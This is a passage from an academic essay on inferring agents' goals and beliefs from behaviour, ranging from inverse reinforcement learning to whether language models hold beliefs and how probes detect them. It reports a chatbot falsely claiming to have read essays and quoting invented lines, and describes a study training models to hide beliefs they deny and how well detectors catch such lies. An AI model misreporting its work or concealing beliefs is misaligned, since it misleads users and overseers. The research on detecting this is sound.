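where *v* can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The first term comes from the agent's behaviour. The rest is a shaping term, with *v* in place of −*Υ*, and the behaviour says nothing about it. Counting gives the same answer. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward function consists of 100 numbers. The observer sees five frequencies in each state, but they have to add up to 1, so he learns only 80 independent numbers. The remaining 20 are the values of *v*.

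An agent's current behaviour reflects both the reward it gets now and what it expects later, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Observing a second agent that has the same rewards but discounts the future differently can separate them. For example, two couriers might both give the ice a 0.6 chance of holding, but one might be in much more of a hurry.

| Discount factor | Ice | Bridge, if she only wants to deliver | Bridge, if she also likes reaching it and dislikes leaving it |
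|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The patient courier takes the bridge in either case. The hurried one crosses the ice if she only wants to deliver the parcel and takes the bridge if she has the odd feelings about bridges.

Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, fix the reward up to an added constant if a certain condition holds. Write *γ*₁ and *p*₁ for the first environment and *γ*₂ and *p*₂ for the second. The condition is that

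*w*₁(*s*) − *γ*₁ Σ *p*₁(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)*w*₁(*s*′) = *w*₂(*s*) − *γ*₂ Σ *p*₂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)*w*₂(*s*′)

can hold for every state and action only if *w*₁ or *w*₂ is constant. In other words, apart from constants, nothing that is a shaping term in one environment is also a shaping term in the other. This is usually true if the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects. When it is only just true, small errors in estimating the two policies can turn into large errors in the reward.

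Amin and Singh have a similar result for agents who choose perfectly. An experimenter who can put a mouse in any maze needs only a few well-chosen ones to learn the mouse's rewards, up to a change of units, unless the mouse is indifferent to everything.

Both results assume that the agent's reward does not depend on where an action leads. Amin and Singh let it depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and the action. This assumption matters when the environment changes. Suppose a new road bypasses the bridge. A courier who gets 4.5 for *setting out* towards the bridge still gets it but no longer loses 5 for leaving the bridge, so her behaviour may reveal the shaping term. A courier who gets 4.5 for *arriving* at the bridge neither gains the 4.5 nor loses the 5. Ng's result implies that a shaping term of this second kind leaves the best policy unchanged in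 every environment with the same discount factor, so an observer could not detect it by adding new roads.

### When the observer does not know how the agent chooses

So far the observer has known how the agent gets from beliefs and goals to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know this. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases, oversights and mistakes. Because they take the environment as known, it also has to include any false beliefs. The observer's task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

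He can't do it. Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always some planner that turns the one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann give three especially simple ways of splitting the courier's behaviour:

| The courier is | How she chooses | Her rewards |
|---|---|---|
| rational | she takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
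| anti-rational | she takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| without preferences | she does what she does regardless of rewards | 0 for everything |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly. New roads and new mazes don't help, because whatever she does there will fit all three as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring simpler explanations favours these silly ones over sensible ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function can compute the policy with a few more lines, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each explanation in the table consists of the policy plus a few lines, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

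A realistic account of the courier would probably be longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and in which situations. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant large number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and this seems to affect what they pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann state its conclusion as a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct account of the courier is a single character.

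Their point about reversal needs no conjecture about human psychology. Whatever the correct account of the courier is, we can reverse both parts of it, so that she wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in the opposite way. The new account is hardly any longer and predicts the same behaviour. The job applicant who pointed to the sentence she wanted to rule out posed the same problem for Davidson's interpreter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, contrasts it with the case of two scientific theories that make identical predictions, where it makes no practical difference which one we use. The choice between accounts of the courier matters a great deal to someone who wants to *help* her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that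 fits all the evidence.

People still judge each other's wants often, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody learned these from observation alone. Lewis's charity, which gives Karl the desires he ought to have, is one example. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, behaviour can't establish that an agent is rational, which Hempel hoped to treat as a factual claim. However, their theorem assumes that the observer has only behaviour to go on. Two couriers with the same policy could work out what to do in different ways, and someone who could look inside their heads might see a difference.

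In practice, researchers choose a planner that they hope is close enough to the agent's own, usually one that chooses perfectly, or nearly perfectly with random errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that all such assumptions are somewhat inaccurate for people, and ask how inaccurate they can be before the inferred reward is badly wrong.

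The courier example shows why small errors might matter. If she gains 4,500 for reaching the bridge and loses 5,000 for leaving it, then with a discount factor of 0.9 this is another harmless shaping term, and the bridge is still worth 9. With a discount factor of 0.91, the bridge is worth 4,500 + 0.91 × (10 − 5,000), or about −41. If her discount factor were 0.91 and an observer took it to be 0.9, he would think that these rewards lead to the same behaviour as a simple wish to deliver parcels, when they would actually keep her off the bridge. He could avoid the mistake by preferring explanations with small rewards to those with enormous ones, but that is a further assumption.

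Real mistakes tend to be less exotic. People often give much more weight to the difference between today and tomorrow than to the difference between two days next month, which no fixed discount factor can reproduce. A man might plan every evening to go running the next morning, but always stay in bed instead. An observer who assumes steady discounting with occasional random slips will conclude that he doesn't want to run, because random slips wouldn't happen every day. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that tested many models of biased choice and found that a wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved. They also cite work showing that a mistake about which options the agent had can sometimes be catastrophic.

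### From behaviour and goals to beliefs

The remaining problem is to find beliefs when the goals are known. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can recover a *world model* from the policy of any agent that is good at pursuing many different goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has no settled meaning. Richens and colleagues use it for an approximation to the transition probabilities. Other researchers also use it for an internal representation of how things are now, such as the position of the pieces in a game.

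The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. The agent's policy takes a goal as an input, so an observer can give it a goal and see what it does. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem also assumes that, for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. With *δ* = 0.1, for instance, it succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent would.

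The observer's method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which half it goes for. Suppose a delivery robot crosses the ice, and a slip just sends it back to the bank. The observer wants to know how likely a slip is. He gives the robot this goal: either turn left and then try the crossing 50 times with at most *k* slips, or turn right and then try it 50 times with more than *k* slips. The robot's first turn shows which half it has the better chance of achieving. If the probability of a slip is 0.2, a good robot will behave like this:

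| *k* | Chance of at most *k* slips | Chance of more than *k* slips | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 69% | right |
| 9 | 44% | 56% | right |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | left |

The robot switches at 10 slips out of 50, so the observer estimates the probability at 0.2. He doesn't need to ask the robot for a probability, look at its program, or see it cross the ice. The estimate is slightly less precise if the robot is less capable. If *δ* is 0.25, the robot may turn left at *k* = 9, since 44% is more than three quarters of 56%, but it can't turn left at 8 or right at 10, so the estimate is either 0.18 or 0.2.

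Richens and colleagues prove that if the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For *P* = 0.2, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals | *δ* = 0 | *δ* = 0.5 | *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 5,001 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.025 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must have an accurate world model if it does that well on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If a slip happens once in a thousand crossings, the error bound on its modelled probability, for a perfect agent on goals of depth 51, is about 0.006, six times the probability of a slip. Such an agent might do just as well if it treated slips as impossible.

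The length of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from an agent that pursues goals only for the next step. Its choices may show that one action is more likely to succeed than another, but both probabilities could be almost anything. The 50 crossings give the observer something to measure against, much as a coin that the man considers fair did in Ramsey's method.

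To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals. None of them met the assumptions of the theorem, because each failed completely at some goals. The observer's average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, consistent with the theorem. So good average performance seems to be enough for the method to work, at least in an environment this small. *General agents contain world models* covers only agents that can see the whole state of their environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments.

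Strictly, the observer has found out how slippery the ice is, not what the robot believes about it. Because the robot is good at its task, its behaviour has to reflect the real ice, whatever goes on inside it. Richens and colleagues say that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows, but add that a small change turns the theorem into one about beliefs. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to some world model of its own, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong. A robot that overestimates the danger, for example, would switch at 15 slips instead of 10.

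This is close to what Savage wanted, with weaker assumptions. Savage's agent has to rank every option, whereas this one only has to choose, and it may plan poorly. But the observer needs to know a good deal about the robot's goals. He sets the goal himself and assumes that the robot adopts it. If the robot took "at most" to mean "at least", or was trying to avoid wear on its wheels instead, he would get the wrong numbers. If the robot receives its goals in a formal language, its builders can check that it interprets them correctly, but if an agent receives its goals in English, the observer faces Davidson's problem again.

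This mirrors the earlier results, since an observer has to see an agent act in more than one environment to learn its rewards, and has to see it pursue more than one goal to learn its world model.

### Predicting agents in new settings

A world model in this sense predicts what each action leads to in the present environment, but not what would happen if the environment changed. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be excellent at pursuing goals without knowing which of two correlated things causes the other. However, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well with a large range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

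Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict what an agent will do after its environment changes. They assume the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, that it chooses the best action according to its own causal model, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where he has watched it.

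Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's recovery depends on the treatment, blood pressure and hidden factors such as fitness. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works and how often patients recover at each level of blood pressure. It must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only two patients in five had before. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models the system might have.

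| Treatment | Recoveries before the change, in both models | Recoveries with the second drug, first model | Recoveries with the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| B | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The two models give the same predictions for every case the observer has seen. They differ for the three in five patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at the new level. The system will choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, so an observer who knows its goal and its whole record still can't tell which it will choose.

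From the record, the observer can infer that B's advantage over A in the system's estimation is between −0.4 and 0.8. If he knew only that recovery rates lie between 0 and 1, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. In other cases the range may lie entirely above zero, and then he can be sure that the system won't choose A. This is more likely if the new situation was already common before the change, or if he has also watched the system in other environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that he can't rule out any choice if the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, without learning what.

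They also look at beliefs about what would have happened. By one common definition, a patient is treated fairly if she would have done just as well in a different group. The system's past behaviour is always compatible with it believing that this is true of her.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the system's goal. If the system is pursuing something else, and he has no idea how that relates to the recoveries he has been counting, B's advantage could again be anywhere from −1 to 1. If he knows that the system's real goal is met in at least 90% of recoveries, he can say that B's advantage is between −0.64 and 0.82. This illustrates Hempel's point numerically. The observer doesn't need to know the goal exactly, because with rough knowledge of it he can roughly predict what the system will do.

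### Inferring goals and beliefs together

In everyday life we are often unsure at first of both a person's goals and their beliefs. Psychologists who study how people infer the two together have built models around Bayes' rule. In these models, the observer considers every combination of a goal and a belief and gives each a *prior* probability before seeing the agent act. The observer multiplies this prior by the probability that an agent with that goal and belief would act as this one did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

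Suppose a player in a maze may want either of two gems. One is behind a locked door, and the key is in box 1 or box 2. The other is in the open. An observer has no idea which gem she wants or where she thinks the key is, then sees her walk towards box 1.

| She wants | She thinks the key is in | Prior | Chance that she walks towards box 1 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the locked gem | box 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
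| the locked gem | box 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| the open gem | box 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| the open gem | box 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

From a single action, the observer has become 83% sure that she wants the locked gem and 83% sure that she thinks the key is in box 1, though he knew neither beforehand. This doesn't refute Hempel, because the observer is still testing pairs of a belief and a goal, and only one of the four pairs makes her walk likely.

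Ying, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, tested a model like this against human judgements. They showed 100 people animations of a player looking for one of four gems, with keys hidden in boxes. At several points, the participants said which gems the player was probably after and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." The researchers used a language model to translate the statements into logical formulas. Their own model then calculated the probability of each formula given the player's moves, assuming that the player plans ahead and usually takes an efficient route. Its estimates correlated with the human ratings at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a version that assumed the player moves closer to the gem without planning to fetch keys, the correlations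 were 0.17 for goals and 0.04 for beliefs.

The player in that study always knew where the keys were. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Tan and colleagues (2024) let the player be ignorant or mistaken. They asked one group of people to write statements about what the player believed, and other groups to rate some of these statements, such as that the player believes there may be a red or a blue key in box 1. The model interpreted the statements using a probability threshold for each word. The player "believes" something if she gives it a probability of at least 0.75, thinks it "might" be so if she gives it at least 0.2, and thinks it "must" be so if she gives it at least 0.95.

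In one animation, the player first walks away from box 3. Both the participants and the model treated this as evidence that she thought box 3 was empty. She then finds nothing in box 2 and turns back towards box 3, and both became less confident that she now thinks it is empty. Their confidence that she had thought so at the start also fell, but by less, because she might have been sure at first and changed her mind.

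Across all the statements, the model's answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.76. The correlation fell to 0.40 without planning, and to 0.10 when the model assumed that the player was right about where everything was. Davidson's principle of charity makes a much weaker assumption, that a speaker is mostly right. But the result shows that an observer who takes charity too far can do very badly when the player is still looking for her keys.

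These figures measure agreement between the model and other observers, not accuracy in identifying someone's beliefs. The researchers designed the player's moves to suggest various states of mind, so there was no independent record of her beliefs to check anyone's answers against. They also chose the thresholds that best fit the ratings, though the full model still did better than the simpler versions when they deliberately gave it unfavourable settings. The studies also don't test Davidson's thesis, because the statements were in the observers' language and the player did not speak.

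How much the observer learns also depends on his priors. If he had initially thought there was only a 10% chance that the player expected the key to be in box 1, her walk would have raised this to 36% instead of 83%. More evidence usually reduces the influence of the prior. If she opens box 1 and looks disappointed, his initial view hardly matters. But her walk is equally likely under the last three rows of the table, so their probabilities stay in the same proportion as before. If two rows gave the same probabilities to everything she might ever do, he would always have to rely on his prior to choose between them.

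In the earlier of their two studies, Ying and colleagues compared two priors. Under the first, every possible arrangement of keys was equally likely. This makes vague statements more probable from the start, since "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "There is a red key in box 1." Under the second, each statement was equally likely to be true or false before the player moved. The model's agreement with people about beliefs was 0.86 with the first prior and 0.92 with the second. People's ratings apparently reflected how strongly the player's moves supported a statement more than how probable the statement was overall.

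Nobody varied the most important priors. A player who wanted to avoid the gem, but failed in just the right way, would make exactly the same moves as one who wanted it and was good at getting it. Ying and colleagues' model excludes such a player because it allows only for players who pursue a gem more or less efficiently. The participants weren't invited to consider her either, since they had to tick the gems that the player was likely to be after.

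## Whether a language model's words reveal beliefs

The player in the maze moved but did not speak. With a chatbot, an observer often has plenty of fluent English but no other evidence. A chatbot is built on a *language model*, a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word.

Davidson discussed machines that produce fluent English in "Turing's Test", an essay from 1990. Forty years earlier, the mathematician Alan Turing had suggested that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and try to work out which was which. In Davidson's simplified version, the interrogator questions a single hidden object and has to decide whether it is thinking. Davidson argued that the interrogator can't:

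1. On a screen, the only sign that the object thinks is that it means something by its words.
2. Unless the interrogator can work out what the words mean, he can't tell whether the object means anything by them.
3. To work out what they mean, he has to know how they connect with things in the world.
4. The screen doesn't show him these connections.
5. So he can't tell whether the object thinks.

A tourist can tell that two people chatting in Finnish mean something without knowing what, but the tourist can also see that they are people. The test hides all evidence of that kind, so the example does not show that the second premise is too strong.

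Davidson accepted that a machine's sensible answers show that there was thought behind them somewhere, but it may have been a programmer's thought. If a programmer who knew about dogs gave the machine rules for combining the word "dog" with other words, the sentences on the screen would be about dogs, but the machine would mean nothing by them.

Davidson's remedy was to let the interrogator see the machine and check whether it produces "That's a dog" when there is a dog in front of it. Even this might not be enough, because meaning also depends on the speaker's past. A man might learn the word "dog" from creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't, which Davidson called "cogs". If he then meets his first real dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because his word means cog. Similarly, a machine that had never had anything to do with dogs might recognise them perfectly and still not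 mean dog by "dog".

Many current models do more than converse in text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes a Google system that joins a language model to a robotic arm and can pick out a bag of potato chips from the things on a counter. Other models take in pictures as well as text, and coding agents edit files, run tests and try again when something fails. An observer can check what the system writes against the facts, such as whether the chips are on the counter or the test failed. This is roughly what Davidson asked for, although a coding agent shares only a small part of our world with us.

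The requirement about the past is harder to assess. A model trained only on text has never encountered a dog. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that dogs caused people to write about dogs, and that this writing shaped the model, so a causal chain runs from dogs to the model. Davidson allowed that somebody's knowledge of dogs must have played a role in the computer's history, but doubted that it was the right role. His story about cogs shows that a word's meaning depends on what its user has had contact with, but not that contact through other people's words is too indirect. Everyone alive today learned the name "Napoleon" through other people's words. Davidson could answer, as he did about "guanaco", that such words must connect somewhere with words we learned through direct exposure. A text-only model has no words learned through direct exposure, but a model that also learned from pictures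 may have some.

Davidson's other main doubt about computers is less persuasive now. He argued that a computer that gives the departure time of a flight from Turin doesn't know when the flight leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He thought that having one belief requires having many others. A current language model can answer questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays at length, so if it lacks beliefs, the reason is not a shortage of information.

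### What the words mean

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask only what a chatbot's words mean, which is a separate question from what the chatbot means. Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke texts you the same sentence. Luke is taking a logic class, and the only sentence he has read about Peano wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. The ants' pattern has no meaning. Luke's message is false, but it is about Peano, even though Luke's only real belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. A chain of earlier uses connects Luke's word with Peano, and Luke doesn't need to know anything about the chain.

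The text that a language model learns from has the same history. If Luke can refer to Peano without having met him or knowing anything true about him, then a model's lack of experience is no reason to deny that its word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, which they find plausible but don't claim to have proved.

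*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a word's history is not enough to determine what it refers to. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed the historical account of names, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people he heard it from. A man who hears of Peano and gives the name to his cat isn't talking about the mathematician when he calls the cat. So if language models have no intentions, they can't inherit the reference of the names in their training text.

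Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the necessary intention may be very slight, since young children use names successfully without being able to say anything coherent about reference. They leave open whether a language model has even this much. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen of text as his only contact with the world. Most people would accept that Izzy can write about Peano. The example is a good answer to the worry about isolation, but it doesn't show that a language model has intentions. When Izzy writes "Get me out of here!", we naturally suppose that he wants to get out, but whether a language model wants anything is part of the dispute.

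Other philosophers think words can have meaning without any such intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2021 that AI systems' words refer, but that existing theories of reference were too centred on humans to explain how. Stone and Stojnić, in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), think the right theory of human language already covers chatbots, because even a person's words can differ in meaning from what the person had in mind. One of their examples comes from the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Calling this reply false assumes that its words have their ordinary English meaning.

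ChatGPT produces the sentences it does because of how people have used the words in them, whereas the ants' pattern resembles English by accident. This seems a good reason to agree with Stone and Stojnić about the sentences, rather than with a sceptic who says that Guinzburg supplied the meaning herself, as someone might do with the ants.

If they are right, an interpreter can look up what a model's words mean without knowing anything about its beliefs. This need not contradict the half of Davidson's thesis on which nobody can identify meanings without knowing a good deal about beliefs. Davidson was asking what a speaker means by the words, and Stone and Stojnić explicitly set aside whether Claude, their example of a chatbot, *itself* means anything. Goldstein and Levinstein compare a model to a person who sounds out French sentences without knowing French. A listener with a dictionary can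 find out that "Marie dort" means that Marie is sleeping, but not whether the person reading it aloud believes this.

### From meaning to belief

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves require both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act on them.

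They think the evidence for the first is strong. In one experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a second program to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The second program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they changed the activity so that it represented a white piece in place of a black one, the model chose moves that suited the altered board, so it had not just memorised lists of moves.

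Sceptics such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan have argued that a language model has no beliefs because all it does is predict words. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and knowing true things, such as where to find food, helped them do that. Keeping track of what is true may similarly help a model predict what people will write. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude only that language models may have beliefs, and that whether they do is largely a question for experiment.

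The answer also depends on what counts as a belief. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and finds good reasons to think that many AI systems have them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that a wide range of theories allow *language agents* (systems built around a language model) to have beliefs and desires. But if beliefs are what make sense of a creature's behaviour, as Davidson thought, a model could represent an Othello board perfectly and still behave too erratically to have beliefs.

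Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection may be that a slight change in how someone asks a question can change the model's answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts the probability of an event at 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins $2 or loses $1, its expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or $0.80, so the two responses seem to conflict. This kind of conflict turned out to be much rarer in the most capable models. Refusing the bet also may not be a sign of disbelief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that nobody can pay a language model its winnings, and that it might not care about money if they could.

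Another reply to the objection is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* offers some support for this. The researchers let a model start reasoning about a question, had several copies continue from that point, and compared the beliefs they found in each. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so it can be useful to distinguish what one run of a model believes from what the underlying model believes.

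Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that the instability may be only on the surface. A model might have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and steady beliefs that it doesn't always express. In that case, we would need to know the model's goal to infer its beliefs, even if we understood every word it wrote.

### Reading "true" and "false" from inside a network

Davidson doubted that looking inside a model would help if its words are unreliable evidence of its beliefs. He compared someone who knows only a machine's program to a man who counts animals but forgets the words "sheep" and "goat". The man can say that animals 1, 2 and 4 belong together and that animal 3 doesn't, but he has no general way to classify later animals. A program describes a machine's states by their form, and Davidson thought that such descriptions could identify each state without letting us sort the states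 by what they are about.

A *probe* is an attempt to find a way of sorting them. As a language model processes a sentence, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and revises them in a series of layers. At each layer, a word's numbers can take in information from the words before it, so by a late layer the numbers for the last word may reflect the whole sentence. To train a probe, researchers do the following:

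1. They collect statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations for the last word at a chosen layer.
3. They give the probe these numbers, but not the statement, and it produces a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
4. They adjust the probe to bring its answers closer to the labels.
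5. They test it on statements about a subject that it was not trained on.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, with impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and added a test in which they negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the share of statements that the probes classified correctly, across three layers. Guessing would give about 50%.

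| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the probes' training data also included the original versions of the statements and negated statements about the other subject. A probe that had found the model's representation of truth should have been about as accurate on negated statements as on the originals. Instead, the probes seem to have learned something else that correlated with truth in the first set of statements.

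Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. The researchers give the probe a statement and its negation, and train it to produce two numbers, *p* and *q*, that make

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

as small as possible. The first part rewards the probe for treating the two as opposites, and the second rewards it for being confident. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 0.16, but if it gives 0.99 and 0.01, the total is only 0.0001. The method therefore can't measure how sure a model is, because it pushes the probe towards extreme answers either way. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, the totals were very low but the probes were right only 50–57% of the time. At the last layer, the average answer was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it. The probe had learned to detect the word "not".

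Better training sets could prevent this particular mistake, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a more basic problem would remain. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is already clear, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected what most people believe would pass the same tests, but it would mislead us about the questions where we most want to know what a model thinks. Consistency doesn't help much, because "true and widely believed" also has a consistent opposite, "false or not widely believed".

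### What a state must do to count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for an internal state. A state can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call the state a belief.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know. |
| Coherence | It treats a statement and its negation as opposites, and gives the same verdict when someone rewords a statement. |
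| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for different subjects. |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. |

Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with Davidson's principle of charity, because a researcher has to assume that a model is right about obvious things, such as where Tripoli is. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test.

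The standard of use rules out states that carry information the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who predicts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and then saying the opposite. The man's predictions are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but his uncle does not believe them. Likewise, a probe could extract the truth from activations that the model uses quite differently.

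Researchers test for use by changing the state and seeing what happens. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and checked whether altering the activations that seemed to represent truth changed its answers. This works because the researchers know what answer the model should give if it is trying to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein note that truthful and deceptive models would both do better with more true beliefs but would write very different things. So even with full access to a network, a researcher who tests for beliefs by their effects has to assume something about goals, as Hempel would have expected.

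More recent probes do better on some tests. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe trained on plain statements to statements in a chat format. Given one true and one false statement, the probe ranks the true one higher 92% of the time in one model and 99% in another. But the researchers warn that it may be detecting how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

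It is hard to tell whether a model's words reveal its beliefs, because nobody has an independent record of what it believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to create one by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that they deny. He looked for evidence of each belief in the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, and checked that the belief carried over to new tasks. Probes had worked fairly well on models that were only told to lie, but they did much worse on these. The best method was to have another AI system read the written reasoning. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. Part of this advantage came from how Cooney chose the models, since he could confirm a hidden belief only if it showed up in their reasoning. His standard for judging the probes therefore also depended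 on interpreting the models' English. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

### Do probes escape Davidson's thesis?

Finding beliefs with a probe requires knowing what words mean, even though the probe receives only numbers. Researchers label the training statements according to their own understanding of the words. Suppose that a model uses "fish" broadly enough to cover whales, as the man on the boat may have done. A perfect probe would output "true" for "Whales are fish", and a researcher might conclude that the model is wrong about whales. The method without labels also depends on meaning, since researchers have to know which sentence negates which, and so what "not" means.

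At best, then, a probe shows which sentences a model holds true, which is the evidence Davidson's interpreter starts from. A reliable probe would still be an advance, because it would remove the need to assume, as the interpreter must, that speakers are usually honest. The remaining problem, working out what the sentences mean, is probably small for most English words, because models learned them from human texts.

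The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that existing methods reveal a complete belief. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called …" with "the Eiffel Tower". If a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs, as Davidson held, it is unclear whether the model believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome or had only acquired new habits in using the words "Eiffel Tower".

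Chalmers wants researchers to build a *thought log*, a running list of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. He presents this as a new version of radical interpretation that starts from a neural network's structure and activity, about which researchers can know almost everything.

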